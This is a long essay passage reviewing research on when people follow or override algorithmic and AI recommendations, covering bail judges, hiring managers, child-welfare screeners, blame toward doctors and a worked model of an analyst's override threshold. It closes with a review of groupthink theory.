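Meehl himself gave an example of a justified override. A formula based on factors such as a professor's age and personality gives a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would override the formula, because it has no information about the leg.

A broken leg in this sense is a fact that the model lacks and that nearly settles the question. An analyst who knows such a fact is much more likely to be right than the 31% average in the example, and she can usually explain why in a sentence. The boatshed message might qualify if the model never received it and the source is reliable. If the model processed the message and correctly gave it little weight, she only has a different opinion of the same evidence.

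People can easily mistake a vivid detail for a broken leg. An interviewer may warm to a job candidate, or a judge may notice something odd about a defendant's address, but neither necessarily predicts anything. Economists have studied how often this happens in two settings where people could override a recommendation on their own authority.

### Hiring managers and bail judges

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. Turnover was a serious problem for these firms because the median worker stayed only 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. The researchers therefore used how long workers stayed as their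 main measure of a good hire.

Workers stayed substantially longer after the firms introduced the test, which suggests that it contained useful information. The researchers then looked at 445 managers and counted an exception whenever one of them hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired, such as a yellow over a green. Managers who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner, even when the researchers compared managers with similar pools of applicants. At the firms that recorded output per hour, these hires were no more productive either. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have made better hires.

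The study had no data on job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have ignored the test. The researchers tried to limit this problem in several ways, but some of the exceptions they counted may not have been overrides. The result also concerns managers' exceptions on average, so some individual exceptions may have been very good decisions.

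Bail judges can be compared more directly with an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

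A judge might override the algorithm just because she wants to release more people than its designers did. To keep this policy difference from affecting their measure of judges' skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead.

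Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the records of judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk.

The judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct on average than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did worse than they would have done by choosing their overrides at random.

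The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for similar defendants, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else was accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release. Such cases are memorable but provide almost no information about the next defendant.

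These judges had few chances to discover a decisive fact missing from the model's data. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and rarely asked the defendant anything. An analyst who has spent a week on one port may have more to add. Still, the study is strong evidence that letting people override a model whenever they like can make decisions worse, even when they are experienced professionals.

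The study is weaker evidence about the value of the judges' disagreement, because a judge's override took effect without anyone else having to agree. It measures the result of granting overrides and cannot show what would have happened if the same objections had gone through a good review.

### When the score itself is wrong

De-Arteaga and colleagues found a more favourable case for human judgement at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that turns a family's administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

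A technical fault then caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, often by recording zero where a family had a history. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated the scores and checked how workers had treated the families whose scores were wrong.

After the tool was introduced, the workers sent more of the high-scoring cases for investigation and fewer of the low-scoring ones, while the share of calls they sent stayed at around 45%. But they didn't follow the tool blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and for 15% of those in the second, which suggests that the workers had noticed a real difference between the groups.

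Workers were less successful when the displayed score was too high. They referred for investigation 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. So they overrode the wrong labels more often, even though this required a supervisor's approval, but they still followed most of them. Some of these families may have needed an investigation anyway, since the score was only one of the things workers had to consider.

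De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still see the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. The workers had also learned the job before the tool arrived. It is unclear whether staff who had always had the score would notice as much, and the question is pressing for any office that hires analysts after installing a model.

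The contrast with the judges partly reflects how the researchers measured success. They treated the recalculated score as correct, so a worker got credit for reaching the answer the tool would have given if it had worked properly. The judges had to outperform an algorithm that was working normally. People may be fairly good at noticing that something in the file is missing from a model's inputs, but much worse at making more accurate predictions than the model. If so, an objection that identifies a missing or false input would deserve more attention than one that weighs the same facts differently.

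### Experts and newer models

These field studies all involve scoring tools much simpler than today's language models. Judges remain willing to disagree with such tools. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk assessment's recommendations 70% of the time. A language model can also argue for its answer, which might make people less willing to object.

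Expertise seems to provide some protection. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The physicians did not show this pattern.

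On the 122 hard questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity*, seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. The paper also reports that people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. This resembles the worked example in which the analyst copies the model half the time, except that here the copying happened on the questions where an independent view would have been most useful.

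The newer studies strengthen the case against letting people override a model freely, because people will be right in fewer disagreements as models improve. They also make it more important to find out what people think before they see the model's answer. Neither point is a reason to discourage analysts from voicing disagreement.

### Whether to discourage objections

A small hurdle to objecting could help if an analyst has some idea of when she is likely to be right, because she might drop her weaker objections and keep the good ones. Suppose that with the 98% accurate model, a hurdle cuts her wrong objections from 196 to 40 and her right ones from 16 to 12. The 90% accurate review, which raised errors from 20 to 25 without the hurdle, would then reduce them from 20 to about 13.

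But the hurdle for dissent has to depend on the quality of the evidence. Asking the analyst to name the fact that the model missed would test this reasonably well. Making her fear for her next posting probably wouldn't, because an analyst with excellent evidence might stay silent if she couldn't risk her job, while a careless one with a secure job might object often.

An office that wanted to let only its best analysts object would have trouble identifying them. A court would have the same problem if it wanted to give more freedom to the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 600 cases per judge, but their estimates were still generally too imprecise to tell reliably how well any particular judge performed. The judges who beat the algorithm had about as many years of experience as the others, so seniority would not have identified them either.

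A manager at the shipping office would have far less evidence. If the analyst in the worked example objected 40 times in a year, she would be wrong in about 28 of those cases. That record would look terrible in an annual review, but the office should expect it from an analyst who flags four fifths of the model's errors.

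## Defaults and the cost of overriding them

An analyst may let the model's answer stand even when she thinks it is wrong, because she expects mistaken objections to count against her in her annual review. Her choice depends on the strength of her evidence and on how her superiors treat people who depart from the model and people who follow it. Economists have modelled this choice and studied it among judges, and legal researchers have asked mock jurors whom they would blame.

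### What makes a recommendation a default

The shipping office makes the model's rating a default by having the software fill in "low" before the analyst opens the file.

Other arrangements can give a recommendation much the same force even when a person still has to enter the answer. An organisation can require anyone who departs from the recommendation to give a written reason or get a superior's approval. Allegheny County, for example, made hotline workers get a supervisor's approval before leaving a "mandatory" case uninvestigated. An organisation can also count overrides but not agreements. A manager with a monthly list of each analyst's overrides will probably question the analyst with the most, while nobody has a list of the wrong ratings that analysts accepted. Some organisations go further and set a target, like the health insurer that reportedly told case managers to keep patients'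 stays within 1% of its model's prediction.

These arrangements can be sensible, since a small hurdle may deter weak objections. But they all make it harder to depart from the recommendation than to follow it, whether or not the recommendation is right.

### Why people stay with a default

The standard example of a default is a pension scheme that enrols employees unless they opt out. Employees may stay in because opting out takes effort, because they assume the employer thinks the scheme is good for them, or because they have come to see the pension as theirs and leaving as a loss. A trained analyst judging evidence differs from an employee who has never thought about pensions, so these explanations may not all apply to analysts.

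Training helps an analyst spot a wrong rating, but it doesn't give her more than forty minutes or shorten the objection form. In the experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when correcting them took more work, and there is little reason to expect busy professionals to be very different.

The analyst usually knows more about ports than about the model, and she may reasonably assume that her managers tested it before making its ratings the default. This implied endorsement may influence her even though it should matter less to someone who can assess the evidence herself. The West Point cadets switched to an adviser's answer more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the public hardly responded to the description. Training may therefore make people more sensitive to an endorsement. This is reasonable if the managers tested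 the model, but it misleads the analyst if they bought it untested because a neighbouring office had one.

In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under uncertainty, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss weighs more heavily than a gain of the same size. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, assume that an algorithm's recommendation sets this reference point. An analyst who wrongly overrides a recommendation of "low" has then lost something compared with accepting it. If losses count twice as much as gains and the two possible mistakes are equally serious, she will override only when she is more than 67% sure that the model is wrong, instead of 50%.

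This is a mathematical result, and McLaughlin and Spiess did not test it on analysts. Their model predicts a stronger effect on people with less experience or less information about the case.

### An illustrative threshold

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how blame and effort combine. It assumes that the analyst cares only about what happens to her. Let p be her estimate of the probability that the AI's recommendation is wrong. Let a be the blame she gets for following a wrong recommendation, b the blame for overriding a right one, and k the effort of overriding, such as the time it takes to fill in the form.

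If she follows the model, her expected cost is p × a. If she overrides it, her expected cost is (1 − p) × b, plus k, which she pays whether or not she is right. Overriding is the cheaper choice only if:

p > (b + k) ÷ (a + b)

| Blame for following a wrong model (a) | Blame for overriding a right one (b) | Cost of the override itself (k) | How sure she must be that the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
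| 10 | 10 | 0 | More than 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | More than 55% |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | More than 83% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | More than 92% |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | No certainty is enough |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | More than 50% |

Once k reaches a, she gains nothing by overriding the model, even if she can prove it is wrong. She incurs 2 units of blame by following it and at least 2 units of trouble by overriding it.

Suppose the office's threshold starts at 92% and it wants to hear more from its analysts. Abolishing the form would lower the threshold to 83%. Blaming people as much for following a wrong model as for overriding a right one would lower it to 55%, and not blaming them at all for honest but mistaken overrides would lower it to 50%. Shortening the form is probably the easiest change, but it achieves the least here. It would matter more in an office where k was already close to a.

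The analyst's threshold can be far from the one the office would choose. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as guarding a port unnecessarily, the office should want the rating raised whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 9%. An analyst with a threshold of 92% would stay silent whenever the chance was between 9% and 92%, even though the office would want to hear from her.

Equal blame may not be enough either. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the analyst was right in 31% of her disputes with the model, and a good review of those disputes removed most of the office's errors. A self-interested analyst who knew this figure would keep quiet in a typical dispute if her threshold was 50%. An office with a good review therefore needs people to object even when they are probably wrong, and they will do so only if they are blamed much less for a rejected objection than for a mistake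 they let through. This seems fair, since a rejected objection does little harm.

Most analysts care what happens to the port. Suppose this concern adds 20 to the cost of following a wrong model, because an attack could be missed, and 2 to the cost of overriding a right one, because a patrol could be wasted. With a at 22, b at 12 and k at 1, the threshold falls from 92% to about 38%. An office with badly designed incentives can still hear objections for years, because its staff are conscientious enough to ignore those incentives.

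### Fear of departing from advice

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the decision-maker dislikes the same errors as the organisation does, but suffers an extra penalty if she makes one against the algorithm's advice.

Suppose a judge considers a crime by a released defendant three times as bad as jailing somebody needlessly. She should release anyone whose risk is no higher than 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. If the algorithm recommends jail, and releasing the wrong person against its advice would bring her a further penalty six times as bad as a needless jailing, her limit falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 6), or 10%. She will then jail defendants whose risk is between 10% and 25%, even though she has already taken the algorithm's information into account and both she and the organisation would prefer to release them.

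The penalty for overriding a recommendation might be an audit, a lawsuit or the pain of a loss, with the recommendation as the reference point. McLaughlin and Spiess show that fear of punishment and loss aversion can lead to identical decisions, so no one could tell from a record of the decisions which one caused them. A manager who wants to reduce the penalty needs to know which it is, because audit rules are much easier to change than loss aversion.

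In the main version of this model, a judge who is certain that the algorithm is wrong still overrides it, because she does not fear making a mistake. When McLaughlin and Spiess add a flat cost for every departure, right or wrong, equivalent to k, people may follow advice that they know is mistaken. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a flat cost less realistic for judges and doctors, but say it fits cases where a designer deliberately makes every departure costly. Requiring an objection form or a supervisor's signature would add such a cost, even if the designer only wanted better records.

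They also prove that a recommendation can make decisions worse than no recommendation. This is clearest when the penalty is high and the person knows much more than the algorithm, because she then follows poor advice closely instead of using her own knowledge. One of their remedies is to withhold the recommendation when the algorithm is unsure, so that people have nothing to override. The argument depends, though, on the person and the organisation wanting the same thing. If a judge is harsher than the law intends, a lenient recommendation might improve her decisions.

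### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky legislators seem to have wanted this kind of influence on judges in 2011. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*, the state had used a scoring system to assess defendants before trial since 1976 but had not told judges what to do with the risk level. When it began to do so, researchers had an unusual chance to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it.

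*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examined about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. A court officer telephoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, and the judge set bail after a few minutes' conversation. The officer could mention the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested, which a points system rated as low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24).

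On 8 June 2011, a new law began recommending that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the points system unchanged. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". The recommendation wasn't strictly a default, because judges still had to state a decision in every case, but they had to give a reason only when they departed from it.

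Before the law, judges released 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judging by the change relative to high-risk defendants, the law raised this share by about 15 percentage points. Albright left out offences for which the law required police to stop making arrests, because the loss of those cases from the courts could have distorted the comparison.

Some of the increase might have come from information, because the law also made officers tell judges the risk level, which had been optional. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point line, since only those below it received the recommendation. Defendants below the line also had a lower risk label and were less likely to have a previous felony conviction (about 40% against 60%), but both differences had existed before the law. After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7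 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. The gap had been 6.5 percentage points before the law, which leaves 6.2 for the recommendation. Albright estimated that judges had used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law, and allowing for the cases in which they had ignored them put the recommendation's effect at 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges had released 16% of defendants just above the line without money bail, so the effect was an increase of 30% to 40%. However, the period before the law lasted less than three months, so the earlier gap is hard to measure precisely.

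A simpler check supports the result. When a defendant had no risk factors and faced only a minor charge, hearing the word "low" could have added very little to what the judge already knew. The rate of release without money bail still rose in these cases, from 66% to about 81%.

The recommendation thus seems to have changed decisions without adding much to what judges knew. Albright suggests that it reduced their liability, because a judge could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. In the threshold model, this lowers a, the blame for following a wrong recommendation, while McLaughlin and Spiess's penalty raises b. Either change makes people less willing to depart from a recommendation.

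But the court records contain no measure of blame. The judges may have complied out of deference to the legislature, or to avoid having to give a reason. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright writes more broadly that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which could include effort as well as blame. Effort alone is an unlikely explanation, because a departure took only a few words.

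Albright cites research with similar findings. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found in 2012 that clerical errors in calculating the recommended sentence affected the sentences judges gave. Hausman found in 2024 that US immigration authorities released half as many detainees after their software stopped recommending release, although its risk predictions changed at the same time.

Even after the law, Kentucky judges required money bail in about half of the cases where the recommendation was not to. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This doesn't necessarily contradict Albright, who studied the first bail decision rather than time in jail. Some defendants can pay their bail and go home, so fewer demands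 for money need not mean many fewer people in jail.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

Blame is easier to study in an experiment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) surveyed 2,000 US adults, as potential jurors, about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

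*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with US and German adults in 2023. The study also included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide whether a doctor was negligent. The table gives the average ratings, and higher numbers mean a more reasonable decision.

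| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| High dose | Accepts | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| High dose | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | High | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In 2020, doctors who rejected advice to give the standard dose scored 1.90 points lower than those who followed it. Part of this gap was a penalty for giving an unusual dose. Among doctors who gave the same dose, those who defied the AI scored 1.22 points lower, both for the standard dose (4.55 against 5.77) and for the high dose (3.87 against 5.09). Giving the high dose lowered the score by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. So these participants cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than about whether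 the treatment was standard.

The penalty for defying the AI was much smaller in 2023. Among US adults, it lowered a doctor's rating by 0.42 points for either dose. Among German adults, it lowered the rating by 0.30 for the standard dose and hardly at all for the high dose. Public attitudes to AI may have changed, but the question's wording also differed slightly between the surveys. The German physicians gave higher ratings overall, though they also rated a doctor who rejected standard advice (5.31) below one who accepted it (6.03).

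A doctor who receives unusual advice from an AI has reasons both to accept and to reject it. Participants in a 2020 study slightly preferred the doctor who accepted it, and Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference in any of their three groups. Rejecting the AI's advice therefore seems most dangerous when that advice matches what most doctors would have done anyway.

Nearly all the average ratings are above the midpoint of the scale, but participants gave ratings rather than verdicts, without hearing expert witnesses or arguing the case with other jurors. The experiments also cover only cases in which the patient was harmed. A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong may still be safer rejecting its advice, because a patient who recovers is unlikely to sue.

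Doctors may be blamed less for an error if they can show that they examined the case before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had examined the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of the jurors thought he had failed in his duty to the patient. The share fell to 53% when he had also examined it beforehand. The researchers didn't test why, but jurors may see an independent reading as evidence of care even when its conclusion is wrong.

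Michael Bernstein and colleagues had used the same hypothetical case in 2025. According to Penn State, jurors in that study were less likely to find the radiologist liable if he had agreed with the AI than if he had disagreed. They also blamed radiologists less when they learned the AI's error rates. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He thinks this pushes radiologists towards unnecessary scans and tests, which worry patients and raise the cost of care.

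### When following the AI brings more regret

Other research suggests that people feel worse after relying on AI than after relying on a person. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being new employees at a consulting firm. They had to prepare a market analysis with help from either a senior analyst or an AI tool, and saw which of the two their colleagues or manager normally used. The scenario then specified which one they chose and that the client was unhappy with the result. Participants rated their regret from 1 to 5.

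Using the AI increased regret by 0.89 points on average, while going against the firm's normal practice increased it by only 0.25. When colleagues or managers normally used AI, the extra regret from using it fell from 1.14 points to 0.62. Participants who followed the firm's practice by using AI reported average regret of 3.8 to 4.0, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 for those who broke with that practice and asked the senior analyst. This suggests that making AI an organisation's normal practice doesn't always shift blame onto people who go against it.

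Part of the reason may be that a senior analyst, unlike software, can share the blame. Participants blamed the technology less than they blamed the human adviser, so more of the blame fell on the person who had relied on it. Some of the psychiatric physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* also expected the blame to fall on the physician. One said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient committed suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. But physicians in the study also worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with the AI.

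People may also think less of those who use AI. Kornowicz and colleagues cite research in which patients trusted physicians less when they used computer-aided diagnosis than when they consulted colleagues or decided alone. If an analyst's colleagues react the same way, leaving the model's rating unchanged could damage her reputation, and she might sometimes override it just to show that she is thinking.

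The regret experiment seriously challenges the idea that following a model always protects people from blame, but it doesn't closely match the shipping analyst's situation. Its participants imagined choosing a source of help, not rejecting an answer that their employer had already filled in. Their alternative to the AI was an experienced colleague, whereas an analyst who objects often has only her own judgement to point to. Someone can also regret following a model even if doing so protected her from punishment. An earlier study by Bogard and Shu, which Kornowicz and colleagues used as their starting point, found that going against normal practice mattered more than using an algorithm, so whether following a model is the safer choice probably depends on the setting.

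### Which mistakes attract blame

The evidence fits together better if blame depends on who chose to use the model. An employee who consults an AI tool on her own initiative must defend that choice if the result is bad. An analyst who leaves a rating alone under her office's rules is following somebody else's choice, just as a Kentucky judge could say that the choice was the legislature's. The AI in the medical experiments was likewise part of the hospital's routine, and its advice carried the most weight when it matched standard care. Using a model should therefore give the most protection from blame when the organisation has officially adopted it and its answer is unsurprising.

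The decision to override a recommendation also depends on which mistakes other people can see. If a judge releases a dangerous defendant, newspapers may report what happens, but nobody finds out what a harmless defendant would have done if released. McLaughlin and Spiess expect people to suffer less for departing from advice when they do so out of caution, as when a doctor orders an unnecessary test. Fear of blame would then make judges more likely to follow a recommendation to detain and less likely to follow a recommendation to release, unless the recommendation itself protected them enough from blame.

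*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers some evidence for this from judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, they became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but shortly afterwards they returned to their usual behavior. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the closer public attention seems to have made the judges more obedient without noticeably improving their decisions.

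The law on following AI advice is unsettled. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, a clinician might be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. The review supports asking clinicians to record their reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation. If the shipping office adopted such a rule, and accepting "low" took as much writing as rejecting it, k would no longer favour the model, though the difference in blame would remain.

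The analyst with the boatshed message wants to rate the threat higher than the model did. If she is wrong, the port pays for some unnecessary patrols. If she stays silent and the armed group attacks, there will be an inquiry, and the blame for following the model could be severe. Whether she is blamed depends on the records. If they show only that the model rated the port "low" and nobody objected, the inquiry will probably concentrate on the model and the people who bought it. If the office also logs who opened each message, she will have to explain why she read the warning and said nothing. Such a log gives her a strong reason to object once she has read the warning, but it could also give her colleagues a reason not to open messages that might contradict the model.

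## Groupthink and conformity when the model speaks first

Whether the analyst's evidence from the boatshed message reaches the report depends partly on what her colleagues do. Suppose ten analysts look at the port that afternoon and none objects to the "low" rating. The officials who guard the ports would probably take this as strong support for the rating, but it could be very weak. When capable people agree on a mistake, observers often blame groupthink. At least three other processes can produce the same unanimity, and the analysts' private views depend on which process occurred.

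| Process | What the analyst privately thinks of "low" | Why her evidence stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | She talks herself into it, or suppresses her doubts | The group's wish to agree crowds out criticism |
| Conformity | She may still think it is wrong | She doesn't want to be the only one who disagrees |
| Unshared information | It looks reasonable, given the little she knows | The group discusses facts that everybody already has |
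| Information cascade | It is probably right, although her own evidence points the other way | She sensibly defers to the model and reports only her conclusion |

A manager who mistakes one of these for another may choose a useless remedy. Telling analysts to be braver, for example, won't stop a cascade, because analysts in a cascade aren't agreeing out of fear.

### Janis's theory

Janis, an American psychologist, introduced groupthink in a magazine article in 1971 and developed the theory in books in 1972 and 1982. In his theory, certain conditions make a group seek agreement, which produces recognisable symptoms. These symptoms lead to defects in how the group makes decisions, which make a bad outcome more likely. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counts 24 variables in the model.

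The most important condition is cohesion, which Janis thought was necessary for groupthink but could not cause it alone. A group's structure can also encourage groupthink if the group is isolated from outsiders, its leader is not impartial, it has no methodical procedure for making decisions, or its members share the same background and ideology. So can its situation, if the group faces an outside threat and sees little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or if recent failures, a very difficult task or a moral dilemma have shaken its members' confidence.

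Janis listed eight symptoms in three groups. The examples here apply them to the invented shipping office.

| Group | Symptom | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating the group | Illusion of invulnerability | The desk has never missed an attack, so its members assume it never will |
| | Belief in the group's own morality | Nobody asks what a wrong rating would mean for ships' crews |
| Closed-mindedness | Collective rationalisation | Members explain away each warning as it arrives |
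| | Stereotypes of outsiders | Members assume the armed group is too disorganised to attack a ship |
| Pressure towards uniformity | Self-censorship | The analyst keeps her doubts to herself |
| | Illusion of unanimity | Her colleagues take her silence for agreement |
| | Direct pressure on dissenters | A colleague tells her that objecting is disloyal |
| | Self-appointed "mindguards" | A colleague keeps her message from the head of the desk |

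Irving Janis predicted that groupthink causes seven defects in a group's decision-making. The group considers too few alternatives and too few objectives, ignores the risks of its preferred choice, and never reconsiders options it has rejected. It searches poorly for information, favours information that supports its choice, and makes no plan for what to do if that choice fails.

Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, quotes Janis as writing in 1989 that a few symptoms are not enough to call something groupthink. An investigator has to find practically all of them, together with the conditions and the defects. An analyst who keeps quiet in a meeting shows only one of the eight symptoms, so Janis would not have called that groupthink.

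### Evidence from historical decisions

Janis developed the theory of groupthink from four American decisions that ended badly: the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the escalation of the Korean War, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted them with the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, and later added the Watergate cover-up to the failures. Starting from known failures is risky because investigators can nearly always find a warning that somebody ignored, and they rarely study groups that ignored similar warnings without bad results.

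Later research tried to be more systematic. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes a study by Herek, Janis and Huth of 19 international crises. When American presidents and their advisers showed more of the seven defects, the results were worse for US interests. This supports the claim that poor decision-making leads to worse outcomes, but a group can make decisions badly for reasons other than groupthink, such as haste.

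In 1992, Tetlock and colleagues tested more of the theory by using published histories to compare ten decisions with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful decision-making. The results matched Janis's classification of his original seven cases. But the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, which Janis had suggested as another likely example, did not fit the groupthink pattern. They also found that agreement-seeking was strongly linked to structural and procedural faults but only weakly linked to cohesion.

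Researchers have since applied the theory to cases ranging from a baseball umpires' dispute to the fall of France in 1940. Rose summarises 17 case studies and writes that each found evidence of groupthink, although the tables in the review list two whose researchers preferred another explanation. Such a high success rate is suspicious. As Aldag points out, some people use the word for any group process that comes before a bad outcome, which makes every group failure groupthink by definition.

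McCauley concluded in a 1989 study that members had come to believe in the decision in most of the groupthink cases, but that in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions they had complied, agreeing in public without being convinced. This distinction matters more for dissent because a leader who asked each adviser in private might have discovered the doubts about the Bay of Pigs, but asking would have been useless in a group whose members had persuaded themselves.

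### Laboratory tests

Experiments support groupthink theory much less than its fame suggests. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) count fewer than two dozen empirical studies in the theory's first 25 years and find that few experiments produced the bad decisions Janis predicted.

Groupthink theory does not specify how its conditions combine. Turner and Pratkanis distinguish a strict reading, in which groupthink requires every condition, from an additive one, in which it gets worse as conditions accumulate. They found no published evidence for either. The evidence better fits a looser reading, in which the effects depend on which conditions are present, but that reading is hard to disprove.

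The evidence that cohesion contributes to groupthink is particularly weak. Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies and found little or no support for cohesion's predicted effects. In some, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with colleagues they know. Mullen and colleagues separately analyzed nine experiments and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Defenders of the theory can reply that experimenters seldom created real cohesion, since telling a few students that they have compatible personalities does not make them as cohesive as a president's inner circle.

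Park ran the most ambitious test of Janis's groupthink theory in 2000, in which 64 teams of four role-played a decision exercise. According to Aldag, only two of 23 predicted relationships received support, and seven were significant in the opposite direction. The teams' decisions had no real consequences, so Park could not reproduce the severe stress that Janis had in mind. Still, if the theory correctly described how its parts fit together, more than two of the predictions should have been supported.

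In *So Right It's Wrong*, the social psychologist Robert Baron (2005) argued that the symptoms of groupthink are real but occur in many ordinary groups, without the conditions Janis considered necessary. In his account, the symptoms require only that members identify with the group, that the group has clear norms about what it thinks, and that members have some doubt about their own ability to judge. If Baron is right, the shipping desk could show self-censorship and false unanimity even without a crisis. A model with a better record than the analysts might make them doubt themselves more, though his work did not concern AI.

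### When a leader states a preference early

Leadership is the part of Janis's theory with the best experimental support. In a 1977 experiment by Flowers that Esser describes, groups with directive leaders suggested fewer solutions and used less of the available information than groups whose leaders encouraged discussion. Leana found in 1985 that groups tended to accept a solution when a directive leader announced it early. But in private, their members expressed less agreement with it than members of other groups did with their leaders' solutions, a difference that the final decisions did not show.

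The head of the desk at the shipping office might keep his opinion to himself, as Janis advised leaders to do, but the model's "low" rating is already on every screen when discussion starts. If he also chose the model, analysts may treat its rating as his opinion. The comparison has limits because the leaders in these experiments were people, and a model cannot give anyone a bad annual review, although the manager who bought it can.

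It is also unclear whether early preferences led to worse decisions. Turner and Pratkanis report that the experiments on leadership, including Flowers's, found no harm to performance. But Esser notes that Flowers did not measure decision quality. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that an early preference narrows discussion, but much weaker evidence about its effect on the quality of decisions.

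Holding members accountable for a decision may counteract some of this pressure. Kroon and colleagues found in 1991 that accountable groups had more trouble reaching agreement, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. Individual accountability had a stronger effect than collective accountability. The researchers repeated the experiment a year later but found similar effects only in groups of men.

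### Conformity and the value of one ally

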